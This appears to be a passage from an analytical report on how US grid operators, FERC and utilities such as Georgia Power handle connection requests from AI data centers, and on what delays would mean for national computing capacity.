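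Georgia Power files a plan every three years that forecasts demand and lists the plants and lines it wants to build. The forecast discounts each data-center request according to how likely the project looks. The commission holds hearings, approves or changes the plan, and later certifies particular plants. Customers then repay the approved costs, plus a return for shareholders.

In January 2025 the commission let Georgia Power set special terms for new customers above 100 megawatts, including longer contracts and minimum bills, and charge them for the grid work they require. The commission can review these contracts. In December 2025 it approved almost 10 gigawatts of new supply in a single decision, mostly to serve data centers. By comparison, PJM spent most of 2026 trying to buy 6.8 gigawatts.

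The risk moves to Georgia's customers. Commission staff had first advised approving only about a third of the supply because many of the expected data centers had not signed contracts. They later settled with the company, which promised that revenue from large customers would hold down a typical household's bill by at least $8.50 a month from 2029. If the data centers don't come, customers could be paying for the plants long after that promise ends. A utility that earns a return on what it builds also has a reason to believe high forecasts. Even with approval, many of the plants won't be finished until around the end of the decade.

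### FERC's orders of 18 June 2026

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads. The request drew more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). FERC chose to deal with each market separately, and on 18 June 2026 it issued orders to the six grid operators under its jurisdiction: PJM, MISO, SPP and the operators in California, New York and New England.

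FERC preliminarily found that each operator's rules appeared unjust and unreasonable, and required each operator to defend its rules or explain how it would fix them. In the PJM order, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC asked for clear application and study procedures, a standard agreement to recover the cost of grid upgrades, and services for customers willing to limit their use. It also asked for terms for power plants that serve a nearby large load. It suggested a threshold of 50 megawatts.

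FERC did not require SPP to answer on study procedures because it was satisfied with SPP's new process, according to Blank Rome's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026). FERC also told the operators to avoid disrupting existing contracts and to allow time for deals close to completion, so any gain in speed will go mainly to later projects.

Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, but he called this the agency's duty and denied that it was a threat (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

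The orders do not bind ERCOT, because its grid stays inside Texas. FERC's *RTO/ISO Show Cause Orders* (2026), a staff presentation, explicitly excludes ERCOT from the jurisdictional operators. Texas wrote Batch Zero under its own law. The orders do cover parts of Texas outside ERCOT, including the Panhandle, which is in SPP, and the Beaumont area, which is in MISO.

Georgia Power does not have to respond either, although FERC regulates its transmission service. Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads* says that FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, encouraged utilities outside the organized markets to file their own proposals and did not rule out a national rule later.

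### The proposals of November 2026

FERC extended the operators' deadline from August to mid-November. All six operators proposed changes between 13 and 19 November. Gayed (2026) compared the proposals for investors in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, drawing partly on an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight.

PJM proposed the largest change to its studies. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM would study large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review. Gayed says that is roughly half the time of the current process. A joint study can also reduce the construction that follows. If a 500-megawatt plant and a 500-megawatt data center apply to connect near each other, separate studies might call for new lines to carry power away from the plant and toward the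 data center. They may need much less new construction if they are studied together.

PJM would also open the interruptible services that FERC ordered for co-located sites to other large loads. These services would be voluntary, unlike the curtailment plan that FERC rejected in October. Customers would have to cut their power use within five minutes of being told to. A customer that failed once would be suspended for up to 120 days, and a second failure would end its service. The start date is less clear. PJM had earlier proposed 1 June 2029 for co-located sites, but Blank Rome reports that FERC urged it to consider an earlier date.

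Four other operators would require customers without firm service to reduce their power use once the wholesale price passed a set level.

| Operator | Price trigger per megawatt-hour | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| SPP | $25 | Limit on upgrade costs shared across the region |
| MISO | $100 | $250,000 nonrefundable application fee |
| New York | $200 | |
| New England | $250 | $50,000 fee and $150,000 study deposit |

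A price of $25 is ordinary in much of the country, so a non-firm customer in SPP could face frequent cuts if the rule works as Gayed describes it. Prices above $250 are much rarer, so a site in New England might run for weeks without an interruption. A company that trains models and can pause its work might accept either trigger, but one that answers users' questions around the clock would probably need firm service or its own generators.

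The operators also want developers to pay more of the cost of grid upgrades. In MISO, a customer would owe its share even if it never built the site. SPP would limit the upgrade costs it spreads across the region to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. A gigawatt campus would therefore get no more regional funding than a 50-megawatt site.

New England's process would begin on 1 June 2027 and apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). FERC had not ruled on any of the six proposals by the end of November. It normally has 60 days to act on such filings, so rulings are likely from mid-January 2027, but it can extend the deadline by asking an operator for more information.

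## Where analysts expect AI computing to be built fastest

For most of 2026, property analysts expected Texas to become the largest data-center market in the United States. But their figures cover different stages of development. A connection request costs little, construction requires a large investment, and a finished building may still have to wait for power. Most of the year's rankings also use data from before the August audit order.

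### Rankings before and after the order

Cushman & Wakefield's *Dallas, Texas Ranked No. 1 Primary Data Market in the World* compared markets worldwide. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026) reported the property firm JLL's count of capacity by state, and CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) covered eight metropolitan areas. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks individual AI sites using satellite images, permits and company statements.

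| Analyst | Published | Data and the order | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cushman & Wakefield | May 2026 | Before | Overall ranking of markets | Dallas first, then Atlanta and Virginia |
| Steele | August 2026 | Before | Capacity built or under construction | Texas 26 GW, Virginia 13 GW |
| CBRE | August 2026 | Before | Capacity under construction | Atlanta first, with 2.9 GW |
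| Epoch AI | November 2026 | After | Large AI sites tracked | Texas 15, Ohio 7, Virginia 7 |

CBRE's result is consistent with JLL's because CBRE covered only eight areas, which leave out West Texas, where some of the largest AI campuses are being built. Those eight areas had 7.5 gigawatts under construction in total, while JLL counted 66 gigawatts across North America.

JLL's *Data center sector enters hyperdrive*, published in February 2026, predicted that Texas would overtake Virginia by 2030. The midyear count already puts Texas at twice Virginia's size, but it includes unfinished data centers. In August, lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke still described Texas as the second-largest market and wrote that its path to first place was "now materially less certain."

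BloombergNEF estimated that the order put about 20 percent of the national data-center pipeline at risk of delay, Utility Dive reported. Lost revenue could reach $8 billion by the first quarter of 2027 if 60 percent of the delayed capacity is for AI. Actual delays may be much smaller. An executive at the power producer Constellation expected developers to answer the audit quickly, without "a meaningful delay in the process," according to New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls*.

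Texas has more sites in Epoch AI's count than any other state, but not more than PJM as a whole. Ohio and Virginia, which are almost entirely in PJM, have 14 sites between them, and Amazon's campus in northern Indiana brings PJM to at least 15. The count is incomplete because Epoch AI concentrates on sites planned for roughly 100 megawatts or more.

The biggest projects are even more spread out. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the five largest sites by planned computing power, which are in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee. None is in ERCOT, and only the Indiana site is in PJM.

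### What each grid offers

Texas has cheap land, a large gas industry, a single regulator and a quick process for connecting power plants. Before the order, utilities there expected very fast growth. CenterPoint, which serves Houston, forecast that load would grow 50 percent by the end of 2029 (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*).

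The audit showed that having a single regulator can also be a disadvantage. Much of the cheap land is far from large transmission lines, and the extra-high-voltage lines that Texas approved for the west of the state in 2025 won't be finished until about 2030. If new plants are late, Texas can import little power to make up the shortfall.

PJM has many more connections to neighboring grids. It also has the fiber networks and cloud data centers of Northern Virginia, which had nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity at midyear by JLL's count. Being near them is valuable for an AI service that exchanges data with other cloud systems or has to answer users quickly. A campus that mainly trains models can be much farther away.

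But Northern Virginia is short of land, permits and power, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, and the capacity shortfall affects all of PJM. Texas and PJM face broadly similar reserve risks. The *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the national reliability standards, puts both grids in its high-risk category.

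### Abilene and two campuses in PJM

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene is the best-known test of how quickly developers can build in Texas. Its closest counterpart in PJM is Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs Anthropic's models. Meta's Prometheus, near Columbus, Ohio, is a useful third case because it generates much of its own power.

The histories below come mainly from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *Meta Prometheus*. IT power means the capacity available to computing equipment, excluding cooling.

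| | Abilene | New Carlisle | Prometheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | May 2024 | February 2024 | April 2022, for the oldest buildings |
| Announcement | January 2025, as Stargate | April 2024 | July 2025 |
| First building running | September 2025 | June 2025 | September 2025 |
| IT power, November 2026 (estimated) | 824 MW | 1,037 MW | 676 MW |
| On-site generation | About 360 MW of gas | Backup generators | 400 MW of gas planned |

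Measured construction time depends on the starting date. Abilene took eight months from announcement to its first working building and New Carlisle took 14, but builders had been clearing land at Abilene for almost eight months before OpenAI announced Stargate.

Measured from land clearing, New Carlisle was ahead of Abilene. After 17 months it had 398 megawatts of IT power, compared with 103 at Abilene. After two years the figures were 626 and 412, and after 30 months they were 910 and 824. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the early gap is probably real, but the gap at 30 months may not be.

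Company accounts can make a project look even faster. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) says construction began in September 2024 and seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI's satellite images show land being cleared seven months before then, and Epoch AI estimates that the seven buildings were running by June 2025.

Satellite images can also mislead, because a finished building may not contain working computers. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI halved its estimate for Abilene in April 2026 after Oracle, which owns the chips, disclosed that only 200 megawatts were operating. Oracle confirmed 618 megawatts on 10 September. Epoch AI inferred the date for the last two buildings from the pace of earlier ones, so that date would not reflect any delay since then.

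The two sites are imperfect tests of their grids' rules. Abilene's first two buildings could use a 200-megawatt substation that dated from 2022, before the AI project existed. New Carlisle's utility, Indiana Michigan Power, owns power plants and plans supply for its own customers, much as Georgia Power does. Both projects also started long before the rule changes of 2026. Still, comparing them gives no evidence that building was much faster in Texas.

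### Gas plants on site

A data center with its own power plant can start before the grid is ready for it. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will use on-site gas to avoid long waits, which probably saves time but raises costs, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

Meta's two gas plants at Prometheus have no grid connection. Ohio regulators approved the first on 9 June 2025, and construction began that month, according to Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*. Infrared video from 31 August 2026 suggested that turbines with a capacity of 139 megawatts were running there. That was less than 15 months after the approval, a small fraction of the usual wait for a plant that joins the grid.

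With Epoch AI's usual allowance for overhead, the whole campus could then draw about 565 megawatts, and those turbines could meet roughly a quarter of that. The share would rise to about half if both plants ran at full output and the campus were at its November size. At Abilene, the gas plant's capacity is about 30 percent of the 1.2 gigawatts planned for the site, though the turbines may supply a smaller share of the electricity the site uses over a year.

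On-site gas therefore makes speed less dependent on grid rules, but developers still need turbines, gas pipelines and air permits. In August, twelve of Meta's tent-like buildings looked complete, but their power plants weren't ready. The second Texas Stargate site, in Shackelford County, is planned to run entirely on gas power generated on site. It had no computing power online in July 2026, about a year after construction began, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*.

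A site that never connects to ERCOT does not need ERCOT's approval to switch on, so the August order gave Texas developers another reason to consider their own power plants. But such a site needs spare turbines or batteries for breakdowns and can't sell surplus power, so many developers will probably want a grid connection eventually.

### Flexible demand and the Duke study

Grids have spare capacity most of the time because their operators plan for a few extreme hours. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated how much new demand US grids could absorb if that demand were reduced when supply was tightest.

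The researchers used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that cover about 95 percent of the country's peak load. They added a constant new load to every hour and capped the total at the area's past seasonal peak. For example, if a grid with a peak of 100 gigawatts gains 5 gigawatts of data centers, the data centers must cut their use by 2 gigawatts in an hour when other customers use 97. The researchers increased the new load until these cuts reached a chosen share of the electricity the new load could have used in a year.

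If new data centers cut their annual electricity use by 0.25 percent, the country could add 76 gigawatts of demand. With a 0.5 percent cut, it could add 98 gigawatts, including 18 in PJM and 10 in ERCOT. Those additions equal about 11 or 12 percent of each grid's peak demand, so neither has a clear advantage by this measure. The 0.5 percent cut equals about 44 hours of complete shutdown a year, but most of the cuts would be partial and spread over more hours.

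The study ignores transmission limits and treats each area as a single point, as though a spare megawatt near Houston could reach any substation in West Texas. It also assumes that enough power plants would be available whenever demand approached its previous peak. The results are therefore an upper estimate of what flexibility could achieve without new construction, and developers can't use them to choose a site.

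Camus Energy, encoord and Princeton University's ZERO Lab modeled the transmission network around six possible sites in PJM. They found that the lines could carry a site's full demand in more than 99 percent of hours, and estimated that a flexible site with its own capacity could connect three to five years sooner. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the software company Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 chips by 25 percent for three hours while urgent jobs continued. A gigawatt campus has more than a thousand times as many chips, so the trial demonstrated the method only on a very small scale.

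### How one project enters several forecasts

A developer that needs 500 megawatts might apply to utilities in Dallas, Columbus and Atlanta and build wherever it gets power first. If each utility adds the project to its forecast, the national total rises by 1,500 megawatts. If each discounts it by half, the total still rises by 750 megawatts, more than the project needs, because no utility can see the other requests.

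ERCOT bases its forecast partly on large loads that utilities report. Texas law requires it to consider projects that a utility vouches for, even when the customer has not signed a connection agreement. With these projects included, ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April 2026 put peak demand in 2032 at 367,790 megawatts, more than four times the record peak. Large loads accounted for over 250,000 megawatts of that, and ERCOT said the forecast was wrong, ABC13 Houston reported.

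ERCOT has also published adjusted forecasts. In 2025 it assumed that large projects would start 180 days late and that data centers would use about half the power they requested, as existing ones had. A 1,000-megawatt data center with a signed agreement and a January 2028 start date would therefore count as about 500 megawatts from the middle of that year. ERCOT applied a further discount to projects without signed agreements. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that the audit could also affect ERCOT's next long-term forecast.

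R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* explains that if a project shows neither activity nor financial commitment, PJM moves its start date beyond the three years that matter most for the capacity auction. The project stays in the long-term forecast, so this check does more to correct auction prices than to remove duplicates. In January 2026, PJM cut its demand forecast for summer 2027 from about 164 to 160 gigawatts, according to Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026).

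Utilities discount data center requests before PJM does. AEP (2025) told PJM that it had 38 gigawatts of requests in Ohio, but it counted only the 13 gigawatts whose developers had paid for a formal study. It then multiplied that figure by 85 percent, the minimum share of capacity that customers must pay for under its tariff, to get 11.1 gigawatts, with demand starting to rise in 2031. A data center could easily use less than 85 percent, since the tariff sets only what it is billed for.

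National totals have the same problems. The consulting firm Grid Strategies adds up forecasts that planning areas file with FERC, and its *Load Growth Forecast Reports* put growth in peak demand at 166 gigawatts by 2030, including about 90 gigawatts from data centers. In slides for NASEO, the association of state energy officials, the firm compared the data center figure with two benchmarks of about 60 and 65 gigawatts, one of them a projection from chip shipments. Chip shipments are a good check because a company can install each chip in only one place.

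### From megawatts to chips

The number of chips that a site can run depends on its power capacity, its overhead for cooling and other equipment, and the power each chip needs:

chips = facility power ÷ overhead factor ÷ power per installed chip

Each building at Abilene has about 103 megawatts of IT power for 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or about 2.06 kilowatts per chip. That figure should include each chip's share of the power used by the server and network. Epoch AI usually assumes that a data center's total power, including overhead, is 1.2 times its IT power for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for others.

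If a new 1,000-megawatt campus has a factor of 1.4 between total power and computing power, it has 714 megawatts for computing, enough for about 347,000 GB200 chips. With a factor of 1.2, it could run about 404,000. Epoch AI rates 50,000 of these chips as equal to 127,000 of Nvidia's older H100s, so 347,000 GB200s would equal about 880,000 H100s.

Ranking grids by megawatts ranks them only roughly by computing, because some chips provide more computing per megawatt than others. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle, which uses Amazon Trainium2 chips, provides about a fifth less computing than Abilene, even though it has about a quarter more IT power. Sites also tend to draw only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because chips are idle at times and equipment needs maintenance.

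### What delays would do to national computing

Three national forecasts of data center electricity use cover ordinary cloud services and storage as well as AI. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* projects that US data centers will use 728 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average draw of 83 gigawatts. *Powering Intelligence 2026*, from the electricity research institute EPRI, projects that they will use 9 to 17 percent of the nation's electricity that year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 forecast, based on equipment shipments, was 325 to 580 terawatt-hours for 2028.

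A 2025 study by EPRI and Epoch AI projected that AI alone would grow from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. At a steady rate, that would have meant less than 10 gigawatts by late 2026. Epoch AI's 99 tracked sites, most of them in the United States, had reached 20.4 gigawatts of total facility capacity by then, so the country is probably ahead of that projection.

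If national AI capacity grows by 7.5 gigawatts a year, from 20 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 50 at the end of 2030, problems with one-fifth of the additions would affect 1.5 gigawatts a year. BloombergNEF considered about one-fifth of the Texas pipeline at risk.

| What happens to one-fifth of the additions | Capacity at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Built on time | 50 GW |
| Delayed by a year | 48.5 GW |
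| Canceled | 44 GW |
| Moved to another region, on time | 50 GW |
| Moved to another region, a year late | 48.5 GW |

At 347,000 GB200 chips per gigawatt, the cancellations would reduce capacity by about 2.1 million chips, and a year's delay would reduce it by about 520,000. The delay would have a larger effect if construction were speeding up, because the final year would then bring the largest additions. A forecaster who sees a Texas project disappear should therefore check whether it has moved to another site. In early 2026, OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene and directed that capacity to other sites, and Microsoft then took a 900-megawatt project next door.

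These figures also assume that companies have enough chips and money to fill every site. Chips could be the tighter limit nationally, since the benchmarks of 60 to 65 gigawatts are well below what utilities are planning for. But some companies have run short of power before chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because he did not have enough buildings with power.

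An August 2026 case study of Anthropic, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing. But in June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies would overtake their cash from operations in the third quarter. Continued growth would then depend more on lenders and investors.

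Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argued that a lack of power was unlikely to stop the national buildout. Electricity makes up only about a tenth of the cost of an AI data center, so developers can afford expensive gas turbines, solar panels and batteries if these save time. Money does not remove every delay, as Meta's unfinished gas plants show, but a company willing to pay that much can often avoid waiting for a slow grid. Grid rules are therefore a better guide to where computing will be built than to how much the country will have.
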